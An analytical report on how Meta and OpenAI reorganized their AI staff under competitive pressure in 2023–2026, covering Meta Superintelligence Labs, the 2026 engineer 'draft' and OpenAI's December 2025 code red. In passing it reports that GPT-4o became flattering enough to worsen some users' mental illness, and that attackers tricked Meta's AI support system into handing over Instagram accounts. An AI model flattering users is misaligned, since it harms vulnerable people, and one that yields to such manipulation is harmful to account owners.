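Meanwhile the people who had built the first Llama were leaving. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the French company Mistral within months. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the original paper's 14 authors were still at Meta.

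### The old structure did produce a competitive model

In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR out of Reality Labs and into Cox's part of the company, next to the generative AI group. He told The Verge that Meta now aimed to build general intelligence, and that many of the best researchers wanted to work on such ambitious problems. He also promised them about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. Competition for researchers seems to have prompted this move more than any single rival's product did.

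FAIR kept its own head, Joelle Pineau, and its own research programme. Llama 3 appeared 91 days after the move, too soon for the move to have contributed much to it. In July 2024 Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. In Meta's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. The release came 512 days after Zuckerberg created the product group, compared with the 414 days Google took to release Gemini Ultra.

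Accounts of Meta's troubles tend to omit this model. The organization that Zuckerberg took apart in 2025 had once caught up with the leading AI companies under roughly the same managers, then fell behind again when the technology changed. In September 2024 OpenAI began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Meta had none.

### DeepSeek and Llama 4

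DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's, on 20 January 2025. Within a week, Meta had reportedly set up four "war rooms". Two were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, one was to study its training data, and the last was to consider changes to Llama's design.

Some FAIR researchers also switched to different work. Yuandong Tian, a research director there, later wrote that managers had asked him at the end of January to help rescue Llama 4. Meta laid him off nine months after that request. His is one of the few documented cases at Meta of a researcher leaving his own research for an emergency.

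The people trying to rescue Llama 4 had about ten weeks before Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April. Meta also previewed a far larger version, Behemoth, which never came out. An experimental version of Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on the voting leaderboard that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped in March, but the version that people could download ranked far lower. *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Neither was a reasoning model, which put both at a disadvantage.

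Within days, Meta faced accusations that it had trained the models on the test questions. A Meta AI executive replied on X that this was "simply not true and we would never do that" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different tests. That is a lesser charge than training on the test questions, and the leaderboard episode supports it. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had just left Meta on poor terms, but Zuckerberg's next actions support this claim.

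### Four changes in five months

The first reorganization was mild, and nobody lost a job. On 27 May 2025 Cox divided the generative AI organization into a product team under Connor Hayes and a unit called AGI Foundations under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The product team got the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and AGI Foundations got Llama and the work on reasoning and voice. FAIR stayed outside both, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations. Cox wrote in the memo that he wanted to give each organization "more ownership" while minimizing dependencies between teams (Axios, *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025). Zuckerberg put another structure on top of this one 34 days later.

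In mid-June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub, joined him to run products. Zuckerberg's memo listed 11 researchers and engineers whom Meta had hired, nearly all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He also moved FAIR and the existing Llama and product teams into the new lab.

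On 19 August Wang divided the lab into four teams. He would run TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), which would train the large models. FAIR would continue under Robert Fergus, Friedman would run products and applied research, and Aparna Ramani would run infrastructure. Wang dissolved AGI Foundations, which had existed for 84 days, and spread its people among the four teams. At about the same time Meta paused hiring across the lab except for "business critical roles", a phrase from a memo quoted in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

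On 22 October, Meta cut about 600 of the lab's jobs, in FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure. Wang told staff that a smaller organization would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push* reports that TBD Lab lost nobody and was still recruiting, and that Meta was also eliminating jobs in its risk division that week.

### How a small new team took over

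Meta first hired people who had knowledge it lacked. Some had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI or on Gemini at Google, so they knew which approaches had worked and, just as usefully, which had wasted months. Companies rarely publish their failed approaches, so a FAIR researcher moved to the same project would have had to discover which ones failed.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg then promised the newcomers' lab more compute per researcher than any competitor had, and announced a data centre called Prometheus that would draw a gigawatt of power. In a small team with this much compute, each member can run more experiments, and fewer people have to agree on which ones get the chips.

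The last part was Wang's authority over the existing teams. He could dissolve Al-Dahle's group instead of persuading it to change its plans, and he could decide which of FAIR's ideas went into the large training runs. His August memo described FAIR as a source of ideas for TBD Lab to test at scale, a much more subordinate role than the one LeCun had designed for it. In 2023 FAIR had released its own language model. By the autumn of 2025 it was one of four teams, with fewer staff, and supplied ideas to TBD Lab, whose members had mostly arrived that summer.

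Google had solved a similar problem in 2023 by putting Hassabis, whose lab it already owned, in charge of its whole AI effort. Zuckerberg evidently decided that nobody inside Meta could do the same job. Wang was 28 and had run a data company, not a research lab, so responsibility for the technical work fell to the people hired with him, especially Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, whom Meta named the lab's chief scientist in July.

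### What the new lab released

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, 282 days after it created the lab. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the lab had rebuilt its "AI stack from the ground up" in nine months, faster than any of the company's previous development cycles, and had deliberately made this first model small. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, treated the model as an early sign of whether the billions Zuckerberg had spent were paying off.

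Meta gave the testers at Artificial Analysis early access, and they scored the model at 52, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier. Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored higher. *Muse Spark* said this essentially closed the gap in a single release, which slightly overstates the result, since the two leading models scored 57. Meta conceded that the model was weaker at programming and at agentic work (carrying out long tasks with software tools), as *Life After Llama* notes. On a test of realistic office tasks it scored 1,427, behind GPT-5.4 at 1,676 but ahead of Google's best model. It was Meta's first large model that outsiders could not download.

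Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July and still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models on at least one programming leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gives scores for all three versions on a revised index, where the April model gets 43 instead of 52. Version 1.1 scored 51 and version 1.2, in August, scored 54. The top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 61. Meta had gained 11 points in four months but was still in fourth or fifth place among the world's labs, because the other labs were also releasing models.

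On 12 October, Meta presented Muse Wonder, the first of its models that it described as equal to the best. Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, that Wonder and its larger version were "true frontier models", and Meta's own benchmarks showed them matching or beating both rivals' latest models. Fried thought readers should watch for independent testing. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the improvement to larger and stronger base models trained at Prometheus, so the compute that Zuckerberg promised in 2025 did not have its full effect until then. Within about two weeks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon became the new leader in Artificial Analysis's rankings.

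Meta also returned to cheaper and more open models. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Muse Ember, which by the company's calculation matches Anthropic's small Haiku model at about a third of the cost.

The most reasonable date for a competitive model is therefore 8 April 2026. If the standard is parity with the leaders, the date is 12 October, day 469, but that relies on Meta's own tests. Meta was much faster than Google by the April date, and did not take much longer by the October one. But Google started in 2022, when far fewer people knew how to build such a model, and by 2025 Meta could hire people who did.

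### The draft of 2026

While the lab was finishing Muse Spark, Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned a much larger reorganization at a January 2026 retreat at his Hawaii compound. Under Project OT, for Organisation Transformation, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, in two waves in May and November. Some displaced employees would move to new units and others would lose their jobs.

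The main new unit was Applied AI Engineering, which Maher Saba, a vice president from Reality Labs, set up in March. He first asked for volunteers. In early April he told staff that Meta had worked with leaders across the company to pick strong software engineers, and that "the transfers aren't optional", according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). Those chosen began to call the process "the draft".

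Later that month Janelle Gale, the head of human resources, announced in a memo that Meta would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May and leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled. A spokesperson confirmed the memo to Ruwitch for *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). On 18 May Gale told employees in another memo that a further 7,000 of them would move to new groups working on AI agents, apps and related products. Bloomberg reviewed that memo for *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March (Quartz, 2026), so the two measures together affected about one in five.

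### Very few of the 7,000 were researchers

The Next Web's *Meta moves 7,000 people into AI roles* notes that Meta did not break down the 7,000 by occupation. The available evidence suggests that few, possibly almost none, were AI researchers. Saba had asked for software engineers. By June his unit had about 6,500 people, whom WIRED describes as engineers and product managers brought together to support the researchers at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Some of the 7,000 went to a central analytics group.

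The 6,500 and the 7,000 overlap but differ because Saba's unit had been taking people since April and some of the 7,000 went elsewhere. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), The New York Times reported that the unit had only about 2,000 staff on the day of the layoffs. Most of its growth therefore seems to have come with Gale's announcement or just after it.

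The engineers mostly made training data. They wrote programming puzzles that Meta's models could not yet solve and judged the models' attempts, and the lab used the results to train the next version. Expert programmers are good at this because the puzzles have to be hard and the solutions have to be right. Many of the engineers hated the work, and one told WIRED that "you have zero purpose in life all of a sudden". Up to 50 people reported to each manager.

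Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, estimated that Meta had taken 30% to 50% of the engineers from its core product, infrastructure and security teams, according to The Next Web's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026). His company-wide estimates range from about a sixth of all engineers to 30%. These estimates are rough because they come from conversations with employees, but even the lowest would make this the largest redirection of staff at any of the three companies.

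It was also short. In a memo on 12 June, Zuckerberg admitted to "mistakes" and said Meta would try to find new roles for people reassigned to train models (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). Later that month, Meta told them it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to a memo that Business Insider obtained and The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) summarizes. The number of people who left the unit is not public.

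### Hiring compared with redirection

By August 2025 Meta had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers for the new lab, in perhaps four months. In 2026 it moved more than a hundred times as many people in less than three months. Ordering existing staff to move is plainly faster than recruiting, but the reassigned staff wrote puzzles, while the recruits set the direction of a model programme. Meta does not seem to have considered its web and infrastructure engineers for the recruits' work, and it was probably right not to.

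Meta spent heavily on the hiring. Besides the $14.3 billion for Scale, The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher. The Scale payment brought in Wang and also gave Meta nearly half of a company that supplies training data. The Forbes contributor Jon Markman has argued that this supply was the real purchase. Still, $14.3 billion would pay for 14,300 retention grants of $1 million each, or more than two for every person in Applied AI.

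Meta did end up paying such grants. Gergely Orosz reports in *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave* that the company started offering senior engineers who resigned between $400,000 and more than $1 million in shares over three years to stay, which it had never done before. Several refused. One draftee, who had been ready to take a lower-paid job at Google to get away, used Meta's counter-offer to get more money from Google and still left. Redirecting staff had seemed to add little expense because their salaries were already in the budget, but it later led to resignations and left their previous work undone.

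Zuckerberg planned for AI agents to do the draftees' old work, but they didn't do enough of it. Code changes to Meta's internal systems rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose only 36%, according to internal figures in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). Serious technical and security incidents rose 40%. At the end of May, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support system. Orosz blames the reassignments for leaving the security teams unprepared.

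Some of Meta's outside hires did not stay long. At least two of the researchers who joined in the summer of 2025 went back to OpenAI within weeks. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". He still joined in October 2025. Eleven months later he was leaving, having delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). If Meta mainly wanted help with those first models, eleven months may have been enough.

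Both methods damaged relations with existing staff, in different ways. FAIR's researchers could see from the hiring that Meta considered people from other companies worth many times as much as them. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, now reported to Wang. He had argued for years that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence, and the company was now betting heavily on them. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start a company based on his own approach. He later called Wang inexperienced in research and said that "you don't tell a researcher what to do". His views had diverged so far from the company's that he might well have left under any structure. Pineau had announced her departure in April, before Wang arrived.

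The draft affected far more people and made employees openly angry. Favourable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told employees that morale was among the worst he had seen in 20 years.

### Was it deliberate adjustment or repeated disruption?

Meta says it keeps reorganizing because the technology is young and the company is adjusting as it learns. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, called the hiring freeze and restructuring of August 2025 "mundane", the ordinary result of planning a budget after bringing in many new people. Zuckerberg defended the transfers in his June 2026 memo, writing that creating new roles had let Meta shrink teams "knowing that if we make mistakes in some places" it could move some people back.

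There is a fair amount of evidence that Meta was right to reorganize in 2025. Llama 4 had failed badly, the old teams had lost most of the people who made the early Llamas, and the new lab's first model was close to the best in the world. Meta would probably have done worse if it had kept its old structure for the sake of continuity.

But Meta changed its AI organization four times in 148 days between May and October 2025 without releasing a major language model, so it had no results to learn from. Nobody could have known in August whether AGI Foundations worked. The important decision came in June, when Meta chose to hire a new team and give it the chips and the authority. The August division followed from that decision, since 50 new people had to be placed in the organization. The May split had no identifiable result. The October cuts may have sped up decisions, as Wang intended, and Muse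 Spark came out less than six months later, but a team that lost nobody did most of the work on it.

The critics have a stronger case against the draft, even though a weak model did not cause it. Orosz grants that the draft, though damaging, gave Meta a restarted programme for coding models and a Muse Spark that was "well ahead" of Gemini. The scores rose between April and August, as expected if the new training data helped. They would also have risen if the lab had just spent four more months on its models, and Meta has published nothing that would separate the two explanations. Zuckerberg also assumed that the people he held in reserve would still be there when he wanted them back, but Orosz found them interviewing at Anthropic and OpenAI.

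Zuckerberg cancelled planning for the second wave of Project OT on the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs. At a staff meeting in July, he conceded that AI agents had not improved as fast as he had expected. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that by September Meta was asking engineers in one of its main AI divisions whether they wanted to manage teams again.

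## What did OpenAI stop, and whom did it move, in December 2025?

OpenAI postponed advertising, several AI agents and its video generator, and temporarily moved staff to ChatGPT. It did not say how many people moved. They seem to have been mostly product engineers, with some researchers whose work was already close to the product, while the long-term research groups kept their own projects. OpenAI planned an eight-week code red, but it lasted more than 13 weeks. The model many people credited to the code red was nearly finished when the effort began, and two of the postponed projects reappeared before it ended.

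### ChatGPT's problems began before Gemini 3

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Critics found it colder than its predecessor, too cautious, and less helpful with simple questions, according to Search Engine Land. The code orange followed in October. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* reports that executives told staff the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI had added safeguards that year after several cases in which ChatGPT conversations might have contributed to mental health crises, some fatal. So the code orange was partly a reaction to the company's own safety measures.

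On 12 November OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, a "warmer, more intelligent" model, as 9to5Mac noted. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and Altman sent his memo 13 days later. OpenAI had been trying to fix ChatGPT since at least October and expanded that effort after Gemini 3, so the 13-day interval is an imperfect measure of how quickly it reacted.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, had been gaining users all autumn. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites web traffic estimates from Similarweb. Visits to Gemini rose 14.3% in November, to 1.35 billion. Visits to ChatGPT fell for the second time that year, to 5.84 billion, but were still more than four times Gemini's total. Among business customers, the investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share at 27%, behind Anthropic at 40% and ahead of Google at 21%. OpenAI disputed Menlo's figures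 and pointed out that the firm invests in Anthropic.

Kahn and colleagues also mention rumours that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than the old ones. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data. If the rumours were right, OpenAI had a research problem that adding product engineers could not have fixed in eight weeks.

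### What Altman ordered

Altman sent the memo on Monday, 1 December. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported on its contents, and Bloomberg spoke to people who knew about it. In all three accounts, Altman prioritized ChatGPT and delayed advertising, but they differ on some details.

The Journal listed the aims as making ChatGPT more personalized, faster, more reliable and able to answer a wider range of questions. The Information's list, as summarized in MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans*, also included image generation, where Google's Nano Banana had become popular. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman called for a "surge" but didn't say which fixes should come first. The accounts are compatible if Altman listed broad goals and left the teams to choose the tasks.

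OpenAI delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a more proactive personal assistant. Bloomberg mentions autonomous agents in general. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds side projects such as the Sora video generator, which would pause for eight weeks. Altman wrote that he was delaying this work, not scrapping it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI ran the code red through daily calls and temporary transfers between teams.

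Altman also told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which meant training models more heavily on users' one-click ratings of answers and relying less on professional evaluators. OpenAI could do this without moving many people, because the change was to the models' training data. It was also risky because, as Schechner and colleagues explain, an earlier shift towards user ratings had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics accused it of worsening some users' mental illness. Altman thought the company had fixed the worst of this and could keep the benefit, the significant rise in daily users that its internal dashboards had shown.

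Two Fortune articles place Altman's warning of "rough vibes" in different memos. The 17 December article places it in the code red memo, but Goldman, writing the day after that memo, places it in a different one from the week before. Goldman is probably right, since the later article was summarizing several weeks of events.

### Who changed work?

OpenAI had about 3,200 employees in December 2025. Even 300 transfers would have been less than a tenth of its staff, and no public data shows whether it moved more or fewer people than that.

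In an interview recorded on 6 February, Simo said that the code red covered ChatGPT and the product research teams, but not Altman's long-term research groups (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*). Some reports implied that nearly everyone was involved, and Gizmodo wrote that Altman was refocusing "all resources" on ChatGPT. Simo had a reason to reassure researchers, but she also ran every product and knew what her own teams were doing. Her description fits the list of delayed projects too. Advertising, shopping agents and Pulse were all products, and the staff available to move from them would have been mostly engineers and designers.

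Still, "product research" teams contain researchers. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference on 9 December that much of the effort was about "the rate at which we see improvement in focus areas within the models" (Fortune (2025)). Improving an existing model's behaviour is a job for people who train models. Most likely, these researchers stayed in their field and worked on different problems. None of these accounts names anyone who left a long-term research project for ChatGPT.

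The code red gave staff already working on ChatGPT extra help and fewer competing demands. One of them told Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted and that the new focus was good for the team. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that leaders call code reds when they want a "focusing effort on one particular topic", and that they explicitly tell employees to drop lower-priority tasks.

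### What the surge could have changed in GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2, which Altman had promised in the memo, came out ten days later. OpenAI said the model had been in development for months, and technical details support that account. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, three months before the memo. Aidan Clark, who led training research, told reporters that OpenAI had made improvements at every stage, including pre-training (Fortune (2025)), and pre-training could not have been redone in ten days.

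GPT-5.2's purpose also suggests that work on it began before 1 December. Altman had asked for a faster and more personal chatbot, but OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as a tool for spreadsheets, presentations and code. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* describes this mismatch. A team that had started on 1 December would presumably have built something closer to what the memo requested.

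The code red may have changed GPT‑5.2's release date. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it up to the 9th. Simo denied that the code red was why OpenAI released the model that week. IBTimes UK says that some employees wanted to postpone it for further development, but gives no source. Even if OpenAI moved the date, it gained 20 days at most, because the original date was also in December. Any gain would have come from a decision by its leaders, who had settled on "next week" by the time they asked anyone to change teams.

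Later releases had more time to benefit from the surge.

| Release | Date | Days after the memo | What the surge could have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 10 | Help with the launch, perhaps an earlier date |
| New image model | 16 December 2025 | 15 | Final adjustments and launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February 2026 | About 65 | Some tuning, though coding was not one of the aims |
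| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 94 | Substantial tuning and testing |

Image generation was on The Information's list, and OpenAI released its image model to match the excitement around Nano Banana. But 15 days is very little time to train and test such a model, so most of the work must have been done earlier. GPT-5.4 is the first release that reassigned staff could have shaped substantially. It scored 83% on OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, as AI Central notes, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2 twelve weeks earlier. OpenAI was releasing a new model every month or two anyway, so some of that gain would have come without a code red.

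The surge probably improved speed, reliability and personalization most. Within weeks, engineers can make an existing model answer faster, fix the faults that cause outages, or change how the model uses what it remembers about someone. These improvements usually reach users as many small updates, so outsiders find them harder to date or measure than a new model.

### When did the delayed projects return?

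Health was the first of the delayed areas to return. On 7 January, 37 days after the memo, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT for medical information, with its own encryption. This may not be the health agent that Altman delayed, since the announcement describes a place to ask questions and connect records, not an agent that acts for the user. OpenAI did not make it generally available to American adults until 23 July, 234 days after the memo.

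Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) reported the advertising plan on 16 January, day 46, nine days after the health announcement. The test began in the United States on 9 February, day 70, and covered adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said in March that it would expand the programme to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

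OpenAI announced both the health product and advertising before the eight weeks were over, and it was showing advertisements to users while the code red was still in force. The health product's encryption and the advertising controls must have taken longer to build than the few days between New Year and the announcements, so either the teams had restarted by late December or some of their members had never stopped. In both cases, the order delayed these projects by weeks at most.

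It is harder to trace what happened to Pulse and the shopping agents. In March an OpenAI spokesperson listed personalization and making ChatGPT more proactive among the company's current priorities, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends ‘code red’ focus on ChatGPT*. Those were Pulse's aims, so the idea was a priority again by then, though the original team may not have been.

The Mainstream expected the end of the code red to bring Sora new features, but OpenAI shut down the app about two weeks later, in the week of 23 March, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026)). OpenAI had announced that investment in December, during the code red. Anyone who had left the Sora app for ChatGPT on an eight-week loan had no app to return to, so for them the surge became a lasting redirection.

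### An eight-week emergency lasted 94 days

OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January, when it would release a second big product update. The company told Kahn and colleagues that this code red, at eight weeks, was longer than usual because of the holidays. Altman gave a similar length, six or eight weeks, for earlier code reds, one of which was a response to Anthropic's Claude.

The code red was still in force on 6 February, when Simo hoped that a new model would end it soon. It ended after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to a report by Heath that MobiGyaan and other outlets relayed. The Mainstream says it lasted nearly four months, but 1 December to 5 March is 94 days, which is a little over three months and 38 days longer than planned.

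Simo's comments suggest that leaders had made a model's release the condition for ending the emergency. If so, any delay to the model would have extended the emergency, which would explain the overrun. The release that ended the code red had little to do with the memo's original aims. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, called it a direct shot at Anthropic.

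Altman said that "everyone's doing code reds out here" in the December podcast interview where he forecast one or two code reds a year, according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman sees a new competitor as something like a pandemic, which a company must fight early and hard. On that view false alarms are acceptable, and there is some evidence that this code red was one. On 11 December Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared" (The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*). The code red was only ten days old by then, so it could hardly have been the reason the impact was small.

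### Did ChatGPT recover?

On 6 February Altman told employees that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month again. CNBC obtained the message, and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026) put weekly users at more than 800 million. His report of renewed growth is the best evidence that the code red worked, but he was encouraging staff, and other causes, such as people returning to work and school in January, may also have contributed.

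The growth seems to have slowed. At 10% a month, ChatGPT would have gone from 800 million users in early February to more than a billion by late April. The New York Times, in an article that DT Next carried as *High-wire act*, put the number at that time at more than 900 million. Both figures are rounded, so the actual growth rate could be quite different, but they fit a slower rate better.

Google's Gemini app also kept growing, from 650 million monthly users in October to more than 750 million by the end of December, according to Singh's *ChatGPT Growing Faster Than 10% Per Month*. Since the whole market was expanding, ChatGPT may have recovered without taking users from Gemini.

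GPT-5.2 put OpenAI back on top of many closely watched tests within ten days of the memo, though mostly for reasons that predated it. The lead was small or brief. By early February, a former employee was telling the Financial Times that people generally agreed Google and Anthropic had the stronger models.

### The dispute over research

With his memo, Altman also took a side in a long argument inside OpenAI about whether to put popularity with consumers or research first. Schechner and colleagues describe him as choosing popularity. The Information reported in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that some employees had noticed a change in how users responded to better models. In earlier years, every big improvement to the underlying model had brought a surge in ChatGPT use, but in 2025 most users no longer seemed to care when the model became more intelligent. If they were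 right, a faster and friendlier chatbot would win more users than a better reasoner.

Many researchers disliked the consequences. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) cites ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing credits, and those who worked on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The Sora and DALL-E teams felt neglected.

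Jerry Tworek, who had led the work on reasoning models, left in January after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders had refused his requests for computing power and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. But Pachocki reportedly doubted Tworek's approach and considered OpenAI's existing kind of model more promising, so the dispute was at least partly scientific.

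Chen rejected the employees' description. He said long-term research still received most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He and the employees may be classifying work differently, because training the next large language model can count as either foundational research or work on ChatGPT.

Most of what the employees described also began before December. Criddle writes that OpenAI had wound down projects over the previous year and refused requests for months. Simo could therefore be right that the code red left the long-term groups alone, even though those groups were in decline. A researcher who can't get computing credits will eventually change topics or employers without being ordered to.

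### The second emergency was about Anthropic

By spring 2026 OpenAI was cancelling projects that it would only have postponed in December. Altman, Simo and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, reviewed the company's work to see what was succeeding, according to DT Next. They decided to invest in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and to build a desktop "super app" from parts of ChatGPT. Staff called the abandoned projects "side quests". These included Sora and a planned erotic "adult mode". OpenAI had announced the adult mode in October and delayed it twice before shelving it in late March after objections from employees, advisers and investors.

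Simo wrote in a memo that too many separate apps had slowed the company down and made quality harder to control (AI Central). Six current and former employees told The New York Times that ChatGPT's early success had given Altman a false sense of security and allowed the distractions. Some staff had set up a private chat, jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", to work out how to build products they had first heard about from his posts.

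Anthropic was now OpenAI's main threat. Its annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's was $24 billion. Simo told employees that catching up where Anthropic was ahead was a "code red". She may have meant this more as a description than a formal declaration, but she said it within weeks of the previous code red ending. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also planned to double its workforce to about 8,000, so it could staff the new priorities by hiring as well as by moving people.

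In December, OpenAI treated Google's chatbot as the emergency, even though Menlo's disputed figures already showed Anthropic well ahead among businesses. It also told staff to delay work on autonomous agents, which are close to what Anthropic was selling. The delay can't have been severe for coding, since OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the middle of the code red and Codex had 1.6 million users by early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). But OpenAI's choice of target resembles the one that Google's engineers criticized at their own company.

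## How fast did researchers really change work, and what slowed them?

Some staff changed work within days of an order. Products usually followed months later, and a competitive model took nine to 17 months unless the company already had one nearly finished. These figures describe whole companies, and none of the three has said how many of its researchers changed work. Explaining the delays therefore means combining a few individual cases with studies of scientists and software teams.

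### Seven orders on one scale

The table covers the seven commercial orders with the most reliable dates. Each interval is the number of days between the order's date in the first column and the date in brackets. For example, Google announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023 and released Gemini 1.0 on 6 December, 230 days later. A blank cell means no reliable figure is public.

| Order | Trigger to order | Order to new work | Time to first release | Time to a competitive model | Share of staff moved | Length of stay |
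|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code red, by 21 December 2022 | 21 at most (30 November) | 21 at most (both fell between 30 November and 21 December) | 90 (21 March 2023) | 414 (8 February 2024) | | 140 planned (10 May 2023) |
| Meta's product group, 27 February 2023 | 89 (30 November 2022) | | 141 (18 July 2023) | 512 (23 July 2024) | | |
| Google's merger, 20 April 2023 | 141 (30 November 2022) | Joint work began before the order | 230 (6 December 2023) | 294 (8 February 2024) | | |
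| Meta's DeepSeek task forces, about 27 January 2025 | 7 at most (20 January) | | About 68 (5 April 2025) | None before the next order | | |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, 30 June 2025 | 86 (5 April) | | 282 (8 April 2026) | 282 (8 April 2026) | | |
| OpenAI's code red, 1 December 2025 | 13 (18 November) | | 10 (11 December) | 10 (11 December) | | 56 planned; the code red lasted 94 (5 March 2026) |
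| Meta's draft, 18 May 2026 | No single trigger | 43 at most (June) | | | 7,000 ÷ 77,986 = 9% | |

For the most part, the table shows that orders take days, products take weeks or months, and competitive models take most of a year or longer. Among the orders, only declarations and task forces came quickly. Google and OpenAI declared their code reds within three weeks of the trigger, and Meta set up its DeepSeek task forces within one week. The three reorganizations took 86, 89 and 141 days, probably because leaders had to settle who would run the new group before announcing it.

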